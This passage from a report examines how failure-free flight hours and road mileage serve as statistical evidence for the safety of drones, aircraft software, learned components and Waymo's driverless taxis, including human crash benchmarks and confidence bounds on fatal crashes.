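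This is a good defence of the method, but it does not establish the 90%. An assessor relying only on a developer's track record would need eight earlier systems, all successful, to reach 90% under the formula (n + 1)/(n + 2). Success here means being 100 times safer than human drivers, and showing that would take billions of miles for each system. Such a prior is more likely to be justified for a simple emergency-braking system than for a learned driver, but it would then cover only the dangers that braking can prevent.

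### The assumptions behind the formulas

All these calculations rest on five assumptions, which can each fail without any visible sign in the numbers.

| Assumption | Example of how it fails |
|---|---|
| The failure rate is constant | The fleet drives in summer, but the claim covers winter |
| Failures are independent | One fog bank affects 50 taxis at once |
| The system does not change | Developers retrain the network halfway through the count |
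| The exposure represents actual use | Test routes avoid the busiest junctions |
| Every failure is on record | Nobody notices a wrong runway position that the pilot ignored |

The overall failure rate per mile can be constant even if failures are more frequent in fog than in sunshine, as long as each mile has the same chance of being foggy. The unit of exposure also matters. Littlewood and Strigini note that failures of flight controls are most likely to endanger an aircraft at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may suit these failures better than a rate per hour. Similarly, a runway detector works only during approaches, and a thousand flight hours could contain 100 approaches on long routes or 1,000 on short ones.

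Cars under test usually receive software updates, so their failure rate may change while the miles are being counted. Zhao and colleagues still accept a constant rate as a first approximation if a fixed safety system catches most of the learned software's errors. But an update could introduce errors that the safety system misses. A later section covers how much of the earlier record still counts as evidence after an update.

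The effect of assuming independence is less obvious. Suppose one mile in a million has a failure, but failures come in runs that average 1,000 consecutive miles. A run then starts only about once in a billion miles, so the fleet has a 99.7% chance of driving 3 million miles without a failure. If failures were independent at the same average rate, the chance would be 5%. When failures cluster this way, a clean record over 3 million miles is almost no evidence about the fleet's failure rate.

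Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend conservative Bayesian inference to cover doubts about whether tests are independent. In some of their scenarios, a record with no failures gives less confidence than a record with a few. A likely reason is that a few isolated failures are evidence against long runs of the same outcome, which a clean record leaves possible. They also find that if an assessor starts with too little confidence, a growing clean record can eventually reduce that confidence. They recommend checking for this before paying for the test.

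Unrecorded failures make every bound on the failure rate too low. If the log captures only a share q of the failures, the bound from a log with no entries is 3/(qT) instead of 3/T. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles for US drivers and an estimated true total of 382, so about half are reported. If a fleet log missed the same share of failures, the bound would double. For a detector that can be wrong without anyone noticing, q is unknown until someone compares its output with an independent position reference on a sample of flights.

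## Using flight hours as evidence in aviation

No fleet can fly enough hours to show that an airliner meets the one-in-a-billion target, but a few thousand hours may be enough for a small drone. Nobody is on board, and a falling drone usually lands where nobody is standing, so regulators can accept many more crashes per hour. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, so that drones pose no more risk to bystanders than crewed aircraft do. If one loss of control in 1,000 kills someone, a drone that loses control once every 1,000 hours is at that limit.

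### Drone hours by level of risk

EASA's drone rules use a method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment. An operator works out a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from 1 to 6, mainly from the drone's size and speed, the number of people below and the chance of meeting other aircraft. The higher the level, the less often the drone is allowed to go out of control.

EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* (2022) sets a limit of 10^(−SAIL) losses of control per flight hour, where SAIL is the Specific Assurance and Integrity Level. EASA uses the rule of three to turn this limit into a test, so a drone for SAIL 3 must fly 3,000 hours without losing control. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *GM1 Article 11 Annex E*, gives flight hours for four levels.

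| SAIL | Highest allowed rate of losing control | Failure-free hours | Time for three drones flying 8 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 hours | 30 | Just over a day |
| 2 | 1 in 100 hours | 300 | 13 days |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 125 days |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years |

EASA's 2022 document applies the method only up to SAIL 3, and the CAA considers it infeasible above SAIL 5. At SAIL 6, the same rule would require 3 million flight hours, which would take three drones 342 years.

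When EASA consulted on the 3,000-hour test, the Polish regulator objected that it amounts to 375 days of flying at 8 hours a day. EASA refused to shorten the test, but it lets manufacturers spread the hours over several drones and replace some of the flying with ground tests that give the same confidence.

As with a taxi fleet, a drone is likely to pass only if it is much more reliable than the limit requires. A drone that loses control on average once every 10,000 hours, a tenth of the rate SAIL 3 allows, still has a 26% chance of failing the 3,000-hour test.

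### Which hours count

Hours flown with one version of a drone are evidence about that version, so the manufacturer has to freeze the design before the count starts. Both regulators refer to ASTM's *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020), which requires at least three aircraft and the same hardware and software throughout. The test team has to follow the flight and maintenance manuals that customers will use. EASA adds that the tests should allow for remote pilots with little experience, because an expert might prevent a crash that a customer would not.

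The hours also have to cover the intended use. The CAA asks for flights that fully represent normal operations and include points at the limits and corners of the envelope. For systems that operate only after something else has failed, it asks for separate tests in which the team causes the failure. A drone could fly 3,000 hours without a failure and never open its parachute, which would be no evidence that the parachute works.

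Three aircraft flying 1,000 hours each produce the same 3,000 hours as 30 aircraft flying 100 hours each, but only the first group shows how parts behave after hour 100. The CAA therefore has the manufacturer set life limits for parts that wear out, based on the aircraft that have flown the most. Wingtra, a drone maker, told EASA that a unit might last only 300 hours, so the test could require ten of them.

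If a drone loses control during the tests, EASA requires the manufacturer to find the cause and agree on a remedy. The manufacturer must then run extra tests to show that the earlier hours are still valid. The count of flight hours then resumes where it stopped. In extreme cases, the extra tests amount to repeating the whole programme. The same applies to any other design change that could invalidate the earlier hours.

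The extra tests are important because the rule of three assumes no failures. Suppose a drone has ten separate flaws, each of which makes it lose control once in 3,000 hours, and the engineers fix each flaw perfectly as soon as it causes a failure. After 3,000 hours in total, about 3.7 flaws remain on average, and the drone loses control about once in 800 hours. If the count resumed after each fix, this drone would pass a test meant to show a rate below one failure in 1,000 hours.

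### Earning a higher level in service

An operator can also collect the hours during paid work. In the CAA's example, an operator starts with approval for SAIL 2, which allows flights over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre. After 3,000 hours with no loss of control, the CAA may approve SAIL 3 and raise the limit to 5,000, with all other operating conditions unchanged. Operators may pool their hours if their drones, procedures and training are equivalent.

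The CAA calls this a "reliability growth model", but unlike the curves that Butler and Finelli criticised, it doesn't assume that the drone is improving. The operator gathers the evidence where a crash would endanger fewer people, then uses it to justify flights where a crash would endanger more.

The number of people below a drone has little effect on how often it loses control if it navigates by satellite. It matters more if the drone uses a learned component to choose a landing spot from camera images, because more people make the images busier. Moving from 500 to 5,000 people per square kilometre changes the component's operational profile, and the 3,000 hours may contain few crowded scenes. The CAA requires the operator to show that the next population band introduces no new hazards, or to address any new hazards by tests or analysis. For this drone, the operator would have to test the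 component on crowded landing sites.

Under EASA's 2025 text, operators of higher-risk flights likewise cannot automatically use the record of the many drones flown in the "open" category, which covers the lowest-risk flights, as evidence.

### Drone type certificates in the United States

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses durability and reliability testing to approve the designs of some low-risk drones. The ASTM standard for this testing limits it to electric drones that fly no higher than 400 feet and have at most 25,000 foot-pounds of kinetic energy, about that of a 1.5-tonne car at 24 km/h. One pilot may control up to 20 aircraft.

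The FAA published criteria for the Wingcopter 198 US, a delivery drone weighing up to 53 pounds, in the Federal Register in 2022. The manufacturer must test the drone across its whole flight envelope, including the most adverse combinations of conditions such as wind, temperature and weight, on a mix of routes that represents the intended use. It must report every flight an aircraft makes after beginning the tests, so it cannot leave out poor results. In separate tests, the manufacturer causes likely failures, such as loss of the radio link or satellite signal, and the drone must stay under control and inside its permitted area.

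The FAA allows no failure that ends in a crash, a loss of control, an exit from the permitted area or an emergency landing outside the recovery zone. An industry group asked the FAA not to restart the flight-hour count automatically after one failure if the manufacturer could find the cause and prove a remedy. The FAA replied that it wanted a successful accumulation of hours and did not intend to include analysis in the process.

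The number of flight hours required depends on where the drone will fly. The FAA first planned to base it on population density, but dropped that plan because density can misrepresent the danger. A drone might cross a city along an almost empty strip of parkland, or fly over a factory district where few people live but many work. The FAA now agrees on the number with each manufacturer based on the planned operation, so crop work in the countryside needs fewer hours than parcel delivery in a city.

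Matternet's M2, which carries up to 4.4 pounds as far as 12.4 miles, was the first civil drone to pass the FAA's durability and reliability tests. Ball (2020) reported in *Matternet Achieves FAA UAS Type Certification Milestone* that the FAA had cleared the M2 to begin the tests, and Matternet (2022) announced the type certificate 28 months later. Hogan Lovells, Matternet's law firm, wrote in *How Matternet’s drone delivery system achieved an industry first regulatory certification* that the M2 made thousands of flights in a wide variety of conditions.

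Calculating a failure rate per hour from a number of flights requires knowing how long the flights lasted. If the M2 had made 5,000 flights of 12 minutes each, it would have flown 1,000 hours, which would support a failure rate below 1 in 333 hours. The same flights would support a failure rate below 1 in 1,667 flights.

Few manufacturers have completed the process. ASSURE's *Establish Risk-Based Thresholds for Approvals Needed to Certify UAS for Safe Operation* (2022), an FAA-funded study, followed several of them for 23 months. The FAA had first estimated that the whole process would take 90 days, but after two and a half years only a few companies had reached the flight tests. Some dropped out, and the change in how the FAA set the hours made it harder to plan budgets and tests. A second model, the Optimus-1EX, received its certificate in 2023 after flight tests, inspections and design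 reviews, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Airobotics Drone Receives FAA Type Certification* (2023).

### How airliners use hours

For large aeroplanes, regulators set an allowed failure rate for each class of severity. They also assign a development assurance level, which determines how strictly engineers must develop and check the software. The last two columns apply the rule of three to a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

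| Effect of failure | Assurance level | Highest allowed rate | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | D | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 9 hours |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 5 weeks |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 10 years |
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

Manufacturers cannot fly the hours in the last two rows before certification, so they argue from the aircraft's architecture. Suppose a flight computer fails once in 100,000 hours, a rate that tests and service records can support. If two such computers failed independently, both would fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. If 1% of failures affected both computers, they would fail together about once in 10 million hours, a rate 100 times the limit. The calculation works for hardware with a measured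 failure rate and separate causes of failure. Two computers that run the same program share its errors. For software, engineers rely on the assurance level instead of a numerical rate.

Engines are the best example of a useful service record. Twin-engine airliners must normally stay within an hour's single-engine flight of a suitable airport. To get an aircraft approved to fly farther away, such as over an ocean, a manufacturer can use a record of at least 250,000 engine hours with that combination of aircraft and engine. US rules allow no more than 0.05 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours for routes up to two hours from an airport, 0.02 for routes up to three hours and 0.01 beyond that.

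At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, the record would include about five shutdowns, enough for a rough estimate. One of the two engines would then stop about 4 times in 100,000 flight hours, and the chance that the other stopped during the three hours to an airport would be about 6 in 100,000. If the failures are independent, the aircraft would lose both engines about 2.4 times in a billion flight hours, even if it were always three hours from an airport. The recorded hours support only the shutdown rate for a single engine, and the much lower rate of losing both comes from having two engines that fail independently. To protect that independence, US rules restrict mechanics from doing the same work on both engines during one maintenance visit.

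Flight hours work as evidence of engine reliability partly because crews always notice an engine shutdown and much of the wear on an engine builds up with use. Software doesn't wear out, and its failures can go unnoticed. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, lets developers use service history in place of some of the usual evidence if they show that they controlled every version, that users reported problems reliably, and that the earlier use resembled the new one. The standard does not accept estimated software failure rates as a substitute for its development requirements.

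The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 shows why old and new use should be compared. It reused navigation software that had worked well on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up sideways speed faster, so a number in the software grew too large for the space reserved for it, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after lift-off. A longer failure-free record on Ariane 4 would not have revealed the problem, because Ariane 4 gained sideways speed more slowly.

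### The warning about software

In its drone guidance, the CAA also warns that some systems, including software, "do not allow accurate analysis" by operating time or repeated trials. It tells manufacturers to use methods suited to the system, such as development assurance, model checking (an exhaustive search of a program's possible states) and coverage analysis, which measures how much of the program's logic the tests have exercised.

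Software fails when an input triggers a flaw, so the mix of conditions matters as much as the number of hours. Suppose a delivery drone flies 3,000 hours without losing control, 1% of them in fog. The 30 hours in fog support an upper bound of one loss of control per 10 hours in fog, which is the SAIL 1 limit. The bound for all 3,000 hours still applies to software under the assumptions listed earlier.

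Regulators disagree about what this means for drones. EASA asked the FAA to add a structured development process for critical software to the Wingcopter criteria, and other commenters asked for DO-178C. The FAA declined both requests. It requires manufacturers to test any software that could affect safety, and argues that flight tests of the whole aircraft give enough confidence for a low-risk drone. EASA's own flight-hour method gives only partial credit towards the requirement for safe equipment and systems, and manufacturers need other evidence about how they developed the equipment and systems.

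The FAA's argument is reasonable for software that holds a small drone level, because such software encounters most of the situations it will face within a few hundred hours. The argument is weaker for a network that reads camera images, since every new street can look different. The CAA's alternatives do not transfer easily to networks either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that almost any input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

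Flight hours can still be useful for a learned component if engineers record more than losses of control. Suppose a delivery drone makes four landings an hour, and in 3,000 hours its network chooses an unsafe landing spot 20 times, each time with nobody there. The drone passes the SAIL 3 test with no failures on record. If engineers review the images from all 12,000 landings, they find the 20 errors and can calculate, with 95% confidence, that the network is wrong at most about once in 410 landings. They can also see whether the errors cluster in shade, rain or crowds.

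### Learned functions in aircraft by late 2026

The clearest case of a regulator accepting a learned function on a crewed aircraft is a Collins Aerospace network that suggests the best cruising altitude to pilots. It replaces a slower conventional algorithm, and pilots can ignore its advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins and the FAA agreed in writing on how the company could show that the network meets the rules. The company's initial submission covered the network's design, operational design domain (ODD), training data and test results. The FAA assigned the function level D, the lowest level with software requirements, and did not relax those requirements because a network was only one part of the system.

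That agreement settles what evidence is acceptable but does not approve a product. EASA took a similar step with *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition prompted by certification projects that included neural networks. It requires developers to meet the objectives of EASA's concept paper, such as assuring the training process and explaining the network's output, but does not set a number of flight hours.

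In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first European approvals to be for runway overrun warning systems, followed by traffic detection. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year. Whether EASA met that date is unconfirmed.

More functions have flown in tests. The table lists four, including the cruise-altitude adviser for comparison.

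| Learned function | Stage reached | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise-altitude advice (Collins) | Agreement with the FAA on how to show compliance | Design, training data and test results |
| Runway guidance for small aircraft (Daedalean) | Flight tests, with advice to the pilot only | Image tests and flights |
| Automatic take-off and landing (Airbus) | Flight tests on an A350, completed in 2020 | About 30 automatic take-offs and landings |
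| Detection of people at a landing site (DLR) | Research flights with a drone in 2022 | 12 flights over mannequins |

These tests include too few flight hours to put a useful bound on the failure rate. Airbus reported more than 500 flights, but used about 450 of them to collect video and only six to test automatic flight. Thirty successful landings imply, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 1 in 10. Daedalean reports that the FAA and EASA each issued a paper on Daedalean's use of neural networks in April 2022, and its undated timeline lists certification of a specific application as the next step.

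Both regulators have started with low-risk functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not at first accept learned components at level A or B, and that the first release of ED-324/ARP6983 will cover only levels C and D. They attribute this to limited operating experience and the lack of an accepted method of assurance for the higher levels. The permitted levels also happen to be those where a large fleet can gather enough flight hours to check the claim. The fleet in the earlier table would need five weeks at level C and ten years at level B.

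The FAA plans to extend approval to more critical functions as it gains experience with the simpler ones. That experience will be useful only if someone notices the errors. A pilot who receives a slightly poor altitude suggestion will probably fly a less efficient route and report nothing. Because the Collins network replaces an existing algorithm, engineers could run both on recorded flights and count how often they disagree.

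## Using road mileage as evidence for automated vehicles

Driverless taxis build up exposure much faster than the first aircraft with learned components. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs nearly 4,000 of them in more than ten US cities, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Through June 2026 they drove 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel in the five areas covered on Waymo's Safety Impact page, and they add about 4 million a week. Cars also have an obvious standard, the human benchmark, which is the crash rate of human drivers in comparable conditions. Most disputes about the record are about which conditions are comparable.

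### How to build a human benchmark

The comparison is a ratio:

R = k / (λₕT)

Here k is the number of the fleet's crashes of a stated severity, T is its mileage, and λₕ is the human crash rate per mile. The denominator is the number of crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. If the fleet has 10 crashes where people would have had 50, R is 0.2, which companies report as 80% fewer crashes.

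Comparisons between automated vehicles and human drivers have to use the same definition of a crash for both. Until June 2025, companies had to report even slight contact to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), while human drivers often don't report it. NHTSA has since set a minimum level of damage close to the one for police reports, but the older incidents remain in the data. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), shows how much the definition changes the result. In about 50 million driverless miles through 2024, Waymo's cars had 372 reported incidents on public roads, or 7.4 per million miles, while human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. The researchers read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called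 the police. They answered yes or maybe for 64 incidents, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate.

Waymo counts only crashes that are hard to overlook: those with any reported injury, an airbag deployment, or a serious injury or death.

Crash rates also depend on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts its own crashed vehicles, so it has to compare them with the crashed-vehicle rate. A fleet that crashed as often as people do would look nearly 80% worse if it were compared with the crash rate.

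The human benchmark also has to cover the same kinds of roads the taxis use. Waymo takes police records and mileage from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and weights each part of a city by the share of the fleet's miles driven there. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do three-quarters of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 3 per million miles. If the taxis do three-quarters of their driving downtown, the benchmark for them is 5. Waymo cannot make the same adjustment for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if taxis drive more at night than other cars, the benchmark is too low and understates Waymo's safety relative to human drivers.

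The last correction is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68. This raises the benchmark for its five areas combined from about 2.6 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo does not make this correction for airbag and serious crashes, which probably understates the human rates for those crashes. It also acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit every city.

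The width of the interval around the ratio depends almost entirely on the fleet's own crash count. Waymo shows this with an earlier result of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, where the interval hardly changes whether the human benchmark rests on 100 million miles or on trillions. The interval covers only chance variation, so if the benchmark uses the wrong streets or the wrong reporting correction, the interval will be just as narrow but in the wrong place.

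### Waymo's record from 56.7 to 271.3 million miles

In 2025, *Traffic Injury Prevention* published a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, led by Kusano, of the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the fleet had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians. At the benchmark rates Waymo has used since, the 85% reduction corresponds to about 2 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 13. With so few crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 44% to 98%.

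Waymo has since updated its figures about every three months. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) covers the first update in the table. The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences on Waymo's page at each date. The percentages used for the first two rows were rounded, so those counts may be off by a few crashes.

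| Data through | Miles | Serious injury or death: actual / expected | Airbag deployed: actual / expected | Any injury: actual / expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 127 million | 3 / 30 | 38 / 211 | 96 / 507 |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 3 / 38 | 47 / 277 | 119 / 663 |
| March 2026 | 220.6 million | 3 / 50 | 66 / 371 | 156 / 863 |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 3 / 58 | 80 / 437 | 183 / 1,024 |

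If we treat the benchmark as exact, the June counts give these 95% intervals:

- Any injury: 79% to 85% fewer crashes.
- Airbag deployed: 77% to 85% fewer.
- Serious injury or death: 85% to 99% fewer.

The number of serious crashes has not changed since September 2025, although the mileage has more than doubled. Recent crashes could be missing, because Waymo needs a police report to put a crash in this category and marks the crash "unknown" if the report has not arrived by publication. Ten missing crashes would make the count 13 against 58, which is still 78% fewer.

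Results for a single city can mislead when the fleet has driven few miles there. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than the benchmark. When Waymo (2026) added the city in June, it estimated that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the fleet's 5.4 million miles there. A fleet with the same serious-crash rate as human drivers would have had no serious crashes over that distance about 30% of the time. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about 10 over the fleet's 67 million miles, so a count of zero there is strong evidence that the fleet has a lower rate.

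The improvement also varies with the type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 crashes with injuries against an expected 404. They had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries against an expected 169, which is only 48% fewer. Those 88 made up nearly half of the fleet's injury crashes.

### An independent check on the benchmark

The IIHS study is useful because it compares Waymo's crash rate with a benchmark built separately from the one Waymo chose. It used police records for whole urban areas, excluded freeways, and did not correct for unreported crashes because it had already removed minor incidents from Waymo's data. Waymo's rate of crashes of the kind people report to police was 60% to 75% lower than the benchmark (95% interval), and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

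The Waymo and IIHS benchmarks agree closely in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's is about one and a half times the IIHS benchmark in Austin and more than three times it in San Francisco. The table gives injury crashes per million miles. The third column divides the IIHS rate by 0.68, Waymo's correction for unreported crashes.

| City | Waymo's benchmark | IIHS human rate, corrected | Waymo's fleet |
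|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.96 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 2.54 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.09 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.87 | 0.67 |

San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo expects human drivers to have, so the difference between the IIHS and Waymo rates there affects the total. The rates probably differ because the IIHS rate covers the whole urban area, while Waymo's reflects the dense streets where its taxis do most of their driving. The years also differ, since the IIHS data stop in 2024.

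Weighting by location is right in principle, and Waymo publishes the mileage and crash data for each small area so that others can check it. But the weighting affects the number of crashes avoided more than the percentage reduction. With the corrected IIHS rates in these four cities and Waymo's own in Atlanta, human drivers would have had about 604 injury crashes instead of 1,024. The reduction falls from 82% to 70%, while the number of crashes avoided falls by half, from 841 to about 420. Waymo wrote in September 2026 that at least 841 people had avoided injuries and called the data "unequivocal". The evidence that the fleet injures fewer people than human drivers would is strong under either benchmark, but the number of injuries avoided is much less certain.

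The IIHS study has its own weaknesses. Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, and the researchers say they can't keep reading every description as fleets grow. Some of its counts are too small to use. It found that Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but that estimate is based on three crashes. Its interval runs from 62% below the human rate to almost four times the human rate.

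### Insurance claims and the question of fault

Waymo counts every crash its cars are involved in, whoever caused it, and does not publish who was at fault, which it considers a legal question. Critics reasonably want to know how often the software causes a crash. The IIHS researchers judged that a Waymo car was the main contributor in 5 of the 64 crashes and possibly the main contributor in 5 more.

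Insurance claims give a different measure of safety because people usually claim against the party they hold responsible. Waymo worked with Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, on two studies of claims. The first covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers, and no bodily injury claims. The second covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. The injury figure is based on two claims, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers, and the interval for the reduction is 72% to 99%.

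The second study also compared the fleet with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than the average car. Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims. This partly answers critics cited by Infobae, who say that a comparison with old cars and distracted drivers mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. The studies are less independent than the IIHS one because Waymo staff are among the authors. Some injury claims also take years to settle.

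An automated taxi that brakes unexpectedly can increase the risk of a crash without being legally at fault, so counting every crash is safer than counting only those in which the taxi was at fault. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) describes an August 2026 crash in which a driver hit a stopped car and pushed it into an empty Waymo taxi. The two drivers said the taxi had stopped for no reason. Waymo said it had stopped for a pedestrian, and police cited the rear driver for following too closely. Waymo's own count, however, excludes crashes in which nothing touches its car, because police data on human drivers exclude them too. It would not have included the Denver crash if the pushed car had stopped short of the taxi.

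### Other objections to the comparison

The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues write that a lower crash rate than people have does not by itself make a fleet safe, because the average reflects how people drive, not how well they could. Waymo compares its software with an attentive, sober driver only in simulated conflicts, since nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. If their injury crash rate were half the average (an invented figure), the rate for Waymo's cars would still be 64% lower than theirs.

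Waymo's taxis also often drive empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty taxi, and 81% of those caused only property damage, compared with 55% when the taxi was occupied. Waymo replies that airbags deploy even in empty cars, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This supports the overall result, but not the exact size of the reduction in injury crashes.

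Another objection is that the cars use only city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). This does not make the comparison unfair, because the benchmark comes from the same counties, but the result applies only to those roads. Freeways are the clearest example, since the published comparison excludes them. According to CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*, California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways after a string of incidents, and Waymo suspended freeway driving everywhere. The record of 271.3 million miles on surface streets would not have predicted this.

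A different criticism is that roads have not become safer in cities with Waymo. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) reports that San Francisco had 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, while deaths rose from 26 to 27. It describes the rise in injuries as 2.6%, but those two counts differ by 0.4%. These totals are weak evidence about the fleet's safety, since humans still do most of the city's driving and injury counts change for many other reasons. They are fair evidence against the claim that robotaxis have already made a whole city safer. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) adds that there are better ways to prevent fatal crashes, even if the technology is less dangerous.

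Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University quoted by Infobae, argues that summary dashboards can serve as publicity and hide unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. An average rate cannot show that a fleet handles a rare situation badly, and 183 injury crashes are too few to reveal a fault that appears once in a billion miles.

### Why the evidence on deaths is still weak

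Waymo does not publish a separate result for deaths because, it says, its fleet has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant one. According to Westword, its cars had been involved in three fatal crashes by late August 2026. All three taxis were empty, and none was considered at fault.

- In San Francisco, a human driver struck a taxi from behind in standstill traffic. NBC Bay Area called this the first fatal crash involving a driverless car.
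- In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a taxi, and a second vehicle then hit him and drove away, as described in Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025). Waymo's federal report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, adds that the taxi was slowing for a right turn and yielding to a pedestrian.
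- In the third crash, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw him against the side of a taxi.

The IIHS data are a closer human comparison for Waymo's three fatal crashes than the RAND figure of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The RAND figure counts deaths on all US roads, while Waymo's three are crashed vehicles on city streets. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, people would have had about 6 fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, so the fleet had about half as many.

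That difference could easily be luck. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes over this mileage about 15% of the time. The 95% interval for the ratio of the fleet's rate to the human rate runs from 0.10 to 1.47, so the data are consistent with anything from 90% fewer fatal crashes than people to 47% more. With three crashes, the formula for k failures gives an upper confidence bound of 7.75 divided by the mileage, or 2.9 per 100 million miles. This is above the human rate, so the record doesn't yet show that the fleet is at least as safe as people on this measure. The crash count covers about two more months than the mileage does, which makes the bound slightly too high.

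With three fatal crashes, the fleet needs 352 million miles to bring the bound down to 2.2, which would take about 20 weeks at its present pace. Each further fatal crash would add about 64 million miles, or 16 weeks. Bringing the bound down to the RAND figure with three crashes would require 711 million miles.

The injury results are firm because injury crashes are common. Human drivers would have had over 1,000 injury crashes in those miles but only 6 fatal ones, so one more or one fewer fatal crash changes the fatality result by a sixth of the human benchmark.

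Deaths have probably not fallen as much as serious injuries, which are down by about 95%. If they had, we would expect about 0.3 fatal crashes in the fleet so far, and the chance of three or more would be less than 1%. A plausible reason is that careful driving prevents the crashes a taxi would have caused, but does much less to prevent a speeding driver from hitting it from behind.

Counting only the fatal crashes that the taxis caused would lower the count to zero and the bound to 1.1 per 100 million miles. The human benchmark would then have to leave out drivers who did not cause their crashes. If they were half of the total, the benchmark would also be 1.1, and the fleet would only just meet it.

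Waymo also cites a simulation in which it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This difference fits the pattern of the three real deaths. The simulation is useful evidence about how the software handles known kinds of crash, but it cannot measure how often new kinds will occur.

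### Miles driven under human supervision

Many more miles come from cars that steer themselves while a person watches. The largest source is Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In November 2025, Tesla reported one major crash for every 5.1 million miles with the system on, compared with about one per 700,000 miles for the average US driver.

The crash rate of a car with a supervising driver describes the system and the driver together, because the driver monitors the system and takes over when it fails. Suppose the system makes one error every 50,000 miles that would cause a crash, and the driver corrects 99% of these errors in time. The car then crashes once in 5 million miles. Without the driver, it would crash once in 50,000 miles, which is 14 times as often as the average driver. A system that made one such error every 500,000 miles, with a driver who corrected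 90% of them, would have the same crash rate. Crash counts alone cannot distinguish these two cases, and only the system's error rate predicts how often the car would crash without a driver.

Tesla's comparison with human driving may also be skewed because owners choose when to switch the system on, and they may do so more on easy roads, where all drivers crash less. A fair comparison would require Tesla to release its mileage by place and road type. Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because other companies with highly automated vehicles publish little or no mileage data.

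Some people use the number of driver takeovers instead, since a takeover seems to reveal an error that the driver corrected. California requires companies that test automated cars on its roads to report their takeovers every year. But drivers also take over for caution or comfort, and they don't notice every error, so the takeover count alone is not enough to estimate how often the system would crash without a driver. Suppose a company reports one takeover every 10,000 miles. If 1 in 50 takeovers prevented a crash, the system alone would crash once every 500,000 miles. If 1 in 5 did, it would crash once every 50,000 miles.

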